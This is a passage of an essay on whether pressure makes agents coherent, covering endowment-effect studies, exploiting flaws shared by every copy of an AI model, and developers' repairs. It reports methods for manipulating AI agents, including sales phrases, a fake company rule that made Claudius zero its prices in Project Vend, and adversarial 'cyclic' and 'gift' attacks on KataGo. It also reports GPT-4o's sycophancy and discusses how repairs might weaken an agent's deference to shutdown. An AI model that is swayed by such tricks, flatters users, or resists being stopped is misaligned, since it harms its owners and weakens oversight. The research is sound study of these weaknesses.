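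Pope answers that the sudden human advance is no evidence that learning systems in general tend to make such leaps. Evolution put enormous resources into learning that animals then lost at death, so a species that began to accumulate its learning was bound to advance suddenly, whether or not that general tendency exists.

The same disagreement arises over coherence, and the earlier illustrative numbers help to settle part of it. With the figures for blunt selection, 0.95 and 0.9, seeing incoherent people raised the probability of weak pressure from 50% to only 51%. Seeing coherent people would have lowered it to

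0.05 / (0.05 + 0.1) ≈ 33%.

Mowshowitz is right that if one outcome would have changed our minds, the opposite outcome must also change them, at least slightly. But the change is tiny if the outcome we saw was almost certain under both hypotheses, and Pope's conclusion requires little more than that.

Mowshowitz also complains that Pope often cites parallels between people and AI when they suggest good outcomes. Pope argues that a comparison is useful when the same causes play the same role in both cases, however similar the cases otherwise look. That standard is sensible, but it applies to lifetime learning too. Pope admits in a footnote that human learning isn't especially informative about AI, though he considers it much more informative than evolution.

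### What culture preserves

Jan Kulveit rejects Pope's claim that animals lose all their learning at death. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, he points out that young animals imitate their parents and that beavers inherit dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which could let the young copy a lot of behaviour. Kulveit therefore doubts that a greater ability to pass on learning explains the rise of humans. Culture may have become a separate evolutionary search that led to things like fire and symbolic language.

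Pope replies that the channels through which animals pass information to their young already carry as much as they can. They give each generation the same head start, whereas human culture keeps growing and so speeds up progress. Kulveit objects that this replaces one puzzle with another, because nobody has explained the threshold that only humans have crossed.

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes (2025) thinks Pope leaves out how people choose among ideas and build on the good ones. A person who realizes a belief makes no sense can drop it permanently, and the next edition of a textbook can leave it out. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that the AI models then available had no real equivalent outside training, because they lost anything they worked out in a conversation once it ended.

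Culture partly substitutes for pooling everyone's lessons about coherence in one brain. Bookkeeping and probability theory preserve what earlier generations learned about keeping accounts and beliefs consistent. But they help only people who use them, and experiments on Allais's problem mostly measure how people choose without them.

### Does experience make people more consistent?

Economists have studied this most closely through the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once you own it. Suppose an experimenter gives each person one of two souvenirs at random, then offers to swap it for the other. If a share x of people prefer the first souvenir, then x of those who received the second should want to swap, and so should 1 − x of those who received the first. If the two groups are the same size, half of all participants should want to swap, whatever x is. In most such experiments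 far fewer people swap, so some people's preferences must depend on which souvenir they received.

John List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, tried this with baseball memorabilia at a sports-card show. Of 74 professional dealers, 45% swapped, compared with 23% of 74 ordinary visitors. Swapping was much more common among visitors with more trading experience, at 47% of the 30 who usually made at least six trades a month and 7% of the other 44.

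Experienced traders may show a weaker endowment effect because people who dislike parting with things give up trading, even if experience teaches them nothing. Suppose half of all new traders have the bias, and 60% of those with it quit, compared with 20% of those without it. Only a third of the remaining traders will have the bias, though nobody has learned to overcome it. List tested for this and concluded that experience itself played a significant part. In 2011 he reported a field experiment that gave some people extra trading experience at random, which better rules out selection, and again found that experience weakened the effect. *Trading Experience Modulates Anterior Insula to Reduce the Endowment Effect* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2016) reported a similar result when inexperienced people were paid to trade.

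People may learn something narrower than consistency. *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* (Engelmann and Hollard, 2010) distinguishes uncertainty about which good one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself. The experiment required some participants to give up what they had in a series of practice exchanges, and their reluctance to swap disappeared in a later test. This suggests that many people are wary of trading. Voluntary markets may never cure that wariness, because people who avoid trading don't find out that it is safe, and a missed bargain produces no obvious loss to learn from. Refusing to trade even protects a person from money pumps, as it did the fruit trader.

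People with more market experience can also show a stronger endowment effect. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, ran swapping experiments with the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania. Those in isolated camps swapped about half the time, as standard theory predicts, but those who lived closer to markets and tourists swapped only about a quarter of the time. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is hard to reconcile with a universal, innate bias that trade gradually removes.

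Experimenters have also run money pumps on people. Many people prefer a safe bet to a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. If someone values the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3, an experimenter can sell them the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $3. Chu and Chu (1990) did this in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, and a few rounds eliminated the inconsistency. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found in *Rationality Spillovers* that the lesson carried over to choices where nobody was exploiting the participants. These people changed quickly, without selection over generations, once the loss was plain, immediate and repeated. This supports the idea that people get too few lessons of this kind in everyday life.

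Ordinary adults remain measurably inconsistent in their choices. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 1,182 Dutch adults divided money between two accounts, knowing that only one, chosen at random, would pay out. Each person made 25 such choices with different budgets and prices. The average score on Afriat's index was 0.88, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the inconsistencies. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth.

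That figure does not establish how much incoherence reduces wealth, because the study did not assign consistency at random. Wealthier people may have had more practice with money, or some other ability may help people both to choose consistently and to save. Older participants were also less consistent than younger ones. We would expect the opposite if people learned steadily from feedback, although ageing and differences in schooling could hide the effect of learning.

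Teaching might work better than waiting for experience, but the evidence conflicts. *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2018) studied a programme in Malawi that randomly gave some secondary-school girls a year of financial support. Four years later, those girls made more consistent choices than the others. *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* (Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce, 2019) tested 2,700 people born shortly before or after the cut-off for a law that kept English pupils in school until 16 instead of 15. The law raised their qualifications and incomes but made no detectable difference to the quality of their choices. General education, like general experience, seems to correct incoherent choices much less reliably than losing money to the same trick several times in a row.

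## What changes when every copy has the same flaw?

People seem to learn quickly when they lose money to the same trick several times in a row, but few ever meet someone who keeps trying it on them. Swindlers have little reason to persist, since people's inconsistencies differ and victims catch on, walk away or complain. A flaw too rare in people to be worth exploiting could be very profitable to exploit in an AI model, because every copy shares it.

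### When a trick pays

A simple formula gives the exploiter's profit:

profit = N(qg − c) − K.

Suppose, for illustration, that an exploiter makes 100,000 contacts (N), gains $5 from each victim (g), and spends $0.50 on each contact (c) and $50,000 on finding the flaw and working out how to use it (K). If the share of contacts with the flaw (q) is 5%, as it might be among people, the average contact brings in $0.25 and costs $0.50. The exploiter loses $25,000 on the contacts and $75,000 in all. If every copy of a model has the flaw, the exploiter makes $4.50 per contact and ends up with $400,000. The exploiter breaks even when 20% of contacts have the flaw.

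More contacts would not make the scheme profitable at 5%, because each one loses money on average. Even if finding the flaw cost nothing, more than 10% of contacts (c/g) would need to have it. Herley (2012) derives the same condition for online fraud in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* If 1% of people are potential victims, targeting everyone pays only if the net gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of an attempt.

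Swindlers can improve their odds by choosing whom to approach. Herley imagines a scammer who can tell a potential victim from a non-victim 90% of the time when comparing one of each, and who gains nine times the cost of an attempt from each victim. If one person in ten is a potential victim, the scammer does best by approaching about 82% of the potential victims and 18% of everyone else. If only one in a hundred is, the scammer does best by approaching about 34% of the potential victims. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts the number of people who lose money about 24-fold. Herley thinks this is why scam emails mention Nigeria. The far-fetched story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, who identify themselves by replying.

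If every copy of a model has the same flaw, an exploiter can identify vulnerable agents just by knowing which model they run on. *Agency and Coherence* predicts that coherent agents will set traps for incoherent ones, and the formula suggests that they will do so much sooner when the incoherent agents all have the same flaw.

### Practising on a copy

A person who hears a clumsy sales pitch will be warier of the next one. But anyone can pay for access to most commercial models and try a thousand versions of an offer, and the copy they eventually exploit will have learned nothing from the failed attempts. This can make K much smaller than $50,000. For *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) spent about $800 on model calls to map the task preferences of 20 models.

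In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo show how a seller might run such a search. They offered AI models pairs of closely matched products, added a sales phrase to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. They scored nine phrases this way, then retested the best one in fresh trials, where it was worth a premium 13.3 percentage points higher than the average of the nine. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a seller's agent gained substantial market share among AI shoppers by making minor changes to product descriptions.

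Many copies also start each session with no memory of the last. The people Chu and Chu money-pumped stopped after a few rounds, but a copy that remembers nothing can lose $5 in every session until somebody intervenes. Even a single long-running agent may forget. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent running a café in Stockholm ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, which ran the experiment, suggested that the agent forgets past orders once they drop out of its context window, the text it can take in at once.

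An exploiter can also take opposite sides of a bet with two copies. Suppose two companies use the same model to insure against late deliveries. The model answers 70% when asked how likely a shipment is to arrive by Friday, but 50% when asked how likely it is to miss Friday. One copy pays a trader $70 for a ticket worth $100 if the shipment arrives by Friday. The other copy pays the same trader $50 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. The trader collects $120 and pays out $100 whatever happens. Each copy has made one bet that looks fair, and without shared memory neither can see the other's. One of the two companies comes out ahead, so its accounts will show nothing wrong.

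The trader could do the same with two people who disagree about the shipment, and both might be coherent. But the copies don't disagree. Either would have given the other's answer if asked the other's question, so each is incoherent by itself. The trader could have sold both tickets to one copy, and uses two only because that makes the trick harder to notice.

### How alike are they?

Copies of one model can be very predictable. Buecheler and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4o two matched headphones at the same price and called one a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers. GPT-4o chose that one in all 144 trials. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model chose whichever product came first about 97% of the time.

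Different companies' models also resemble each other, though less closely. Wang and colleagues had 20 models from ten providers choose one of two questions and answer it. For each model, they ranked ten types of question by how often it chose them. The median correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For job tasks, such as work from real estate or health care, the correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models had almost nothing in common. The models diverged further when they had tools and free time. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

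Wang and colleagues did not test people, so their correlations don't establish that models are more alike than people are. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared 102 people with seven models from different developers. They asked for creative uses of everyday objects and scored how much the answers differed in meaning, with 0 for identical answers. The models averaged 0.459 and the people 0.738. Telling the models to be as original and bold as possible raised their score only to 0.576. Two other creativity tests showed smaller or similar gaps in the same direction.

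*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports similar repetition across more than 70 models, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) finds its evidence weak. The earlier study had no human baseline, and 20 to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas passed its threshold for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers by changing the prompt. But when they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers involved a river.

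Models also make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. People taking a test also fall for the same tempting answers, so some of this overlap comes from the questions. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate overall, so better models may not make more varied mistakes.

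Two models can make the same mistake and still each be consistent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closer to measuring incoherence. They gave 15 open models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, and counted how often two models each accepted both claims. For a typical pair of models, this happened on 1.5% of simple factual items and about 21% of items that asked whether one passage implied another. Part of the cause was a general tendency to say yes, which a bettor could exploit by offering such a model a bet on each claim.

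Using models from different families helped very little. Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' judgements from their internal activity, which was more accurate than using their text. On one such measure, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For example, if two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of the claims. A correlation of ρ adds 16ρ percentage points, so lowering ρ by 0.1 removes only 1.6 points.

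Farmers face a similar problem with uniform crops. In 1970, most of the maize in the United States shared an inherited trait that made hybrid seed cheaper to produce. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, and the disease destroyed about 15% of the national crop. In a more varied crop, a strain that can infect one plant often fails to infect its neighbours, just as a trick that works on one person often fails on the next. Unlike a fungus, though, a trick spreads only when people or programs pass it on.

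### An office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) let many people try to exploit one agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers through the messaging service Slack. Staff persuaded it to issue many discount codes, and others used those codes to bargain down their own prices. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also bought many more metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid, which caused the shop's largest single drop in value. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would drop discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

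For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius a record of what it had paid for each item, a way to collect payment in advance, and instructions to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes Cash's failings partly to both agents running on the same model and having the same blind spots, which made Cash a poor check on Claudius.

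Improvement was hard to measure because employees were tiring of demanding discounts. Anthropic then handed the shop to journalists at *The Wall Street Journal*, about 70 of whom eventually had access, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. One journalist needed more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All". Another cited a fake company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero, according to FlowingData. Within days, Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, according to the *Journal* article quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*. The article's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars.

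Many people at the shop shared the work of finding a weakness, which reduced K for each of them, but nobody used one trick on thousands of copies. A free snack isn't worth the effort of sending 140 messages, but if the same messages worked on every shop that used the model, the total gain could be many times greater than the effort. Anthropic warned after the first phase that agents based on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons.

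### Incoherent, ignorant or gullible?

Most of Claudius's losses were not failures of coherence. Even a perfectly coherent agent can lose money because it doesn't know some fact or is gullible enough to believe a lie. A money pump or Dutch book, by contrast, works even if the exploiter knows no more about the world than the victim does. The trader with the two delivery tickets knew how the model would answer but not whether the shipment would arrive. A rough test for incoherence is whether the agent would still accept the trades after being told everything the exploiter knows about the goods or events.

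By this test, the journalist with the fake rule exploited gullibility, and Claudius was ignorant when it quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. Its generosity is harder to classify. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made it behave like "a friend who just wants to be nice", and an agent that valued pleasing customers above profit could be coherent and still ruin its owner. The best candidate for incoherence is Claudius's decision to bring back the discount codes, because it had accepted the argument against them and apparently had no new reason to change its mind.

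The sales phrases that Buecheler and colleagues tested also divide this way. GPT-4o would pay about 13% more for a product with the best-seller claim, which may be sensible or gullible, depending on whether the claim is true. But it would also pay about 22% more for a product when the description said that nine out of ten buyers keep it and the rival's said that one in ten returns it. This is incoherent, because both lines state the same fact. Paying extra for a product because it comes first in a list is also incoherent, and GPT-4o mini would pay up to 14% more for that. The premium for the wording about returns varied widely between models, and was about 8% for a Claude Sonnet model and zero for Llama 3.3 70B. Although most of these models are now old, the differences suggest that an exploiter who finds an inconsistency in one model can expect it in copies of that model, but not in all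 other models.

Some inconsistencies come from poor arithmetic. A buyer that picks a different subscription only because a seller has reworded the fees is incoherent, even if the cause is a calculation error. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) had an AI buyer choose between two simulated subscriptions whose sellers could describe the same fees in three equivalent ways. The buyer chose a best offer 84% of the time with a calculator, and 69% of the time when it saw a verified total price instead. But when Ning worked out how profit-seeking sellers would respond, the buyer's guaranteed benefit was only 33 units with the calculator, compared with 53 with the verified price. The errors it still made with the calculator seem to have come where sellers could profit from them. This illustrates how an agent can make fewer mistakes and still be easier to exploit, although the ranking is uncertain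 because repeating the analysis on resampled scenarios sometimes reversed it.

### What limits the losses

Companies give their copies different instructions and tools, and most models' outputs are partly random, so a trick will not work every time. Buecheler and colleagues rewrote one product description in twelve truthful ways and found that the premium GPT-4o would pay ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. Changing the AI shopper's instructions moved the premiums for the strongest phrases by up to about eight percentage points. This variation reduces q, but it may not reduce it enough to make the trick unprofitable. In the earlier illustration, an exploiter still makes $50,000 if the trick works on only 30% of copies. Randomness can even help the exploiter, because a copy that refuses an offer and keeps no memory of it may accept the same offer in the next session.

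Ning notes that a profitable error may exist without any seller finding or exploiting it. A company can make looking for such errors less worthwhile by limiting what each agent may spend. The *Journal*'s agent could place orders of up to $80 without approval, according to Briefly. If every copy has the flaw, the exploiter breaks even when the gain per victim is c + K/N, which is $1 with the original numbers, so a cap of 99 cents per session would make the trick unprofitable. But if a program made the contacts for one cent each and finding the flaw cost $800, the cap would have to be below 1.8 cents, which is too little for most purchases. A cap also protects the owner without making the model more coherent, and smaller losses give the developer less reason to correct the flaw.

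## Do developers' repairs make an AI more coherent?

If a trick works on every copy of a model, the developer has a good reason to stop it, and can change all the copies at once. But the developer can often stop the trick without changing the model's preferences, so the repair doesn't necessarily make the model more coherent.

### The repair cycle

A patch is a change a developer makes to a model, or to the system around it, to stop a known failure. When someone exploits a flaw or stumbles on it, the developer faces complaints, refunds or bad press. Engineers then reproduce the failure, find a change that prevents it and send the change to every copy.

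Natural selection cannot target a correction in this way. A forager's losses do not make a helpful mutation more likely to arise, and chance eliminates most of those that do arise. A developer can see which trade went wrong, try several fixes on a test copy and discard the ones that fail. Unlike a species, a model also has saved earlier versions, which the developer can restore if the chosen fix causes problems.

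The cycle can also stall. AI Impacts notes that anyone who can change an agent, like the agent itself, must notice the inconsistency and expect a large enough loss before acting. For example, the two companies that bought opposite delivery bets from the same trader each saw a fair-looking bet, so neither had an obvious reason to complain. A flaw that costs each of a million users one cent a year would probably survive too, unless the developer monitors total losses.

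### A repair that began with complaints

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of how it repaired a model that flattered users. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that each copy receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the behaviour before the rollback, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* OpenAI thanks the people who spoke up.

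Flattery matters for coherence because a model that agrees with whoever is talking will contradict itself when two users disagree. OpenAI's training had probably made the flattery worse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

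User feedback therefore helped to cause the problem as well as to fix it. People who enjoy being agreed with click thumbs-up, and a developer hears about the inconsistency only from users who notice something wrong. The rollback also restored any inconsistencies in the previous version. For the longer term, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process, let behavioural problems block a launch and refine its training to steer models away from flattery. These changes could make answers more consistent across users, though the new tests would detect only the behaviour they were designed to measure.

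### What a patch changes

Suppose a developer learns that someone is money-pumping the fruit trader, which pays to go from apple to quince to pear and back to apple. The quickest repair is to leave the model alone and restrict what it can do. A filter could block any trade that returns the agent to an earlier holding with less money. The developer could also cap the agent's spending or refuse to deal with the swindler. The trader's preferences still form a cycle, so it will start losing money again if someone removes the filter or finds a trade that the filter doesn't recognize, such as one in which the trader gives up a pear and gets an apple and a paperclip.

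Fine-tuning on the failing case does change the model. The developer could train it to refuse the quince when it holds an apple, which would break this cycle. Because the same parameters affect many choices, the training may also change how the model trades other fruit, making those trades more or less coherent.

Developers can attempt a more ambitious repair by training the model on a general principle, such as giving every option a single value before choosing. Consistency training does this when it teaches a model to give the same answer however a question is worded. If the model applies the principle everywhere, one round of training can remove inconsistencies that nobody has found. But the model may learn to apply it only in cases that resemble the training examples.

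### How many cycles are there?

The number of possible cycles grows quickly. With 100 options, the number of different groups of three is

(100 × 99 × 98) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 161,700,

and the preferences within any one of them could form a cycle. If just 1% did, there would be 1,617 cycles. A developer who waited for complaints and fixed ten cycles a week would need about three years, even if no repair caused a new problem.

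The count overstates the work in one respect, because the 161,700 triples share only 4,950 pairwise comparisons. Suppose an agent ranks the options consistently from 1st to 100th, except that it prefers the 60th to the 10th. Each of the 49 options between those two then forms a cycle with them. For example, the agent prefers the 10th to the 30th, the 30th to the 60th, and the 60th to the 10th. Correcting the one bad comparison removes all 49 cycles.

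But a developer can't tell from a complaint about a cycle which comparison is bad. Suppose the developer trains the agent to prefer the 30th option to the 10th. This breaks the reported cycle and leaves the other 48. It also creates 19 new ones, because the agent still prefers the 10th to each option from the 11th to the 29th, and each of those to the 30th. The original trick no longer works, but the agent now has 67 cycles instead of 49.

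A general principle avoids this problem. If the agent gives each of 100 options a number and always chooses the option with the higher number, those numbers determine all 4,950 comparisons and no cycle is possible. Repairs that teach this habit could do far more for coherence than many individual fixes. But it is hard to get a trained network to apply the habit beyond the cases it has seen.

### KataGo

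Researchers have tested this difficulty most thoroughly in the board game Go. KataGo is a freely available program that learned mainly by playing against itself and now plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead before each move. Tests on KataGo show how far repairing a program against one trick protects it against similar tricks. They can't show whether repairs make preferences consistent, because losing at Go usually comes from misjudging the board, which is ignorance rather than incoherence.

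In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker first learned to lure KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. They then added a filter that let KataGo pass only when passing could not change the result. The attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

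They then trained a new attacker against the filtered version, and it found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. This "cyclic attack", named after the ring and unrelated to cyclic preferences, won 97% of games against the unfiltered program at 4,096 search steps per move, much more search than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. The attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

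In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 the program beat the original attacker in 94% of games without any search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps. It still won by capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way.

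In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own retraining, which by then used more of these positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case KataGo's design was causing the weakness. The table also includes the earlier ban on passing. Its rows are not directly comparable because the amount of search varies.

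| Defence | Wins for the known attack | Wins for a new or retrained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | 0% | 96% |
| Practice from ring positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent | 90% |
| Different kind of network | 2.5% | 78% |

Retraining the attacker that won 92% of its games took 8% as much computing as the defence. Human players find the different rings similar and about equally easy to defend against. But KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what they have in common. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which KataGo only met an opponent with its own blind spots.

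*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, had described two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that training could fix, or it might have so many errors that a new attacker could always find another. The later results fit the second possibility better. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that didn't involve rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 search steps.

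However, the repairs did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that one attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 search steps, but in only 27% at 65,536. Another attacker beat the network from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games at 512 steps and 4% at 4,096. In that experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so ways to find attacks with less computing could allow much broader training. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, and no published test of later networks seems to exist, so the attack may no longer work on those.

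Unlike KataGo, a language model can read an explanation of the principle behind a repair. This may help the repair generalize, but a model can explain a rule correctly and still fail to follow it. KataGo is a good reason not to assume the underlying flaw is gone just because an old trick has stopped working.

### What do developers want to repair?

Developers have a motive to bring an agent's preferences into line with their own. As AI Impacts notes, this makes the agent coherent only to the extent that the developers' preferences are coherent. Suppose a shop's marketing team wants its AI agent to grant refunds generously and its finance team wants it to refuse them. If the developer trains the agent to satisfy whichever team is checking, the agent may end up with the same conflicting preferences.

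Developers also have little reason to remove an AI's deference to them. Stopping on request is part of what makes an agent useful to its developer, and nobody will report it as a fault, though dropping a project the agent has worked hard on may look wasteful if we judge it by the project alone. A swindler could exploit this deference by impersonating the developer, but the natural repair would be to have the agent check who is giving the order.

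Deference could still disappear as a side effect of other repairs. AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. As it becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on a rate near twelve. It will then want much the same things as before but waste less, and so pursue its goals more forcefully. A developer who trains an agent not to abandon long projects might therefore make it slower to stop when told, unless the training also includes cases in which stopping is right.

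*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safety requires some departures from expected-utility maximization. Suppose a robot weighs the value of its task against a fixed bonus of 5 for being switched off. If the task is worth 3, it switches itself off and is useless. If the task is worth 10, it stays on even when told to stop. Its preference about shutdown must instead depend on the instruction it receives. Even then, a bonus of 5 for obeying cannot outweigh a task worth 10, so the paper ranks obeying the shutdown instruction above any task value and lets task value decide only between options that are equally obedient.

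This ordering violates continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility, which could be expensive. An agent that puts obedience absolutely first would pay a dollar to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of disobeying, and also to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls such arrangements almost money pumps, because the buyer pays a fixed price for a change that the seller can make as small as they like. He allows that the principle against such payments may be less secure than the principle against paying for nothing. A developer worried about the cost could cap what the agent spends on tiny risks and keep the priority on shutdown.

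### Can an incoherent agent avoid exploitation?

If every departure from expected-utility maximization exposed an agent to losses, developers who kept fixing the behavior that caused those losses would eventually produce an expected-utility maximizer. Some critics of coherence arguments deny that any theorem shows that every departure exposes an agent to losses. The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximization exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but it isn't about losses. The Dutch book theorem is about losses, but it restricts only beliefs. The complete class theorem connects avoidable losses with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

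Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. An indifferent agent will prefer whichever option comes with an extra cent. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the options, adding a small bonus to one doesn't make the agent prefer it. For example, someone torn between a job in Rome and a job in Oslo may be just as torn after the Rome employer adds $10 to the salary. An agent with such gaps cannot be an expected-utility maximizer, because utilities are numbers, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

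Others reply that every theorem needs assumptions, and they cite a simple theorem that does concern exploitation. If an agent has a price for every possible swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences contain no cycle. But this theorem doesn't cover the critics' case, because an agent with a price for every swap has no gaps in its preferences.

The critics suggest that an agent with a gap in its preferences can avoid exploitation by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose an agent has an apple, and has a gap between apples and oranges that a few cents cannot close. Its preferences allow it to swap the apple for an orange, then pay a cent to swap the orange for an apple, which would leave it a cent poorer. But they don't require it to accept either swap. If it follows the rule after giving up the free apple, it refuses to pay a cent for another and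 keeps the orange.

The critics also argue that this rule never makes the agent choose against its preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A earlier and must now choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but the rule excludes B because B is worse than A. Then both B and C are worse than A. An agent that knew the offers in advance would have foreseen this and taken A, so it would never face this choice. The argument assumes that the agent knows the offers, can predict its own choices and has transitive preferences, which means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

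Gustafsson has a cleverer pump for gaps. The agent starts with an apple and gets up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the game:

1. Pay one cent and keep the apple.
2. Pay two cents and keep the apple.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay one cent.

At the fourth offer, the agent has no preference and might accept or refuse. If it refuses the third offer, it therefore risks ending up with an orange that costs a cent, and it can't get anything it prefers to the free orange it would have by accepting. A cautious agent therefore accepts the third offer. At the second offer, it is choosing between accepting an apple that costs two cents and refusing to get a free orange, and again might do either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying two cents for the apple instead of one. The only outcome of refusing that it would prefer to the one-cent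 apple is a free apple, which it expects never to reach. So it accepts the first offer and pays the cent, though it could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all four offers.

The critics' rule also blocks this pump. Once the agent has refused the free orange, it won't pay a cent for one, so it can safely refuse the third offer and keep its apple. Once it has refused the one-cent apple, it won't pay two cents. It can therefore refuse the first offer without risk.

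Gustafsson replies that an agent has no reason to keep to such a rule. By the fourth offer, the free orange is no longer available, so it is a sunk cost. The agent has no preference between its apple and the one-cent orange, so taking the orange isn't irrational. He accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to stick to their plans when they don't prefer to depart from them, but he thinks rationality doesn't require this.

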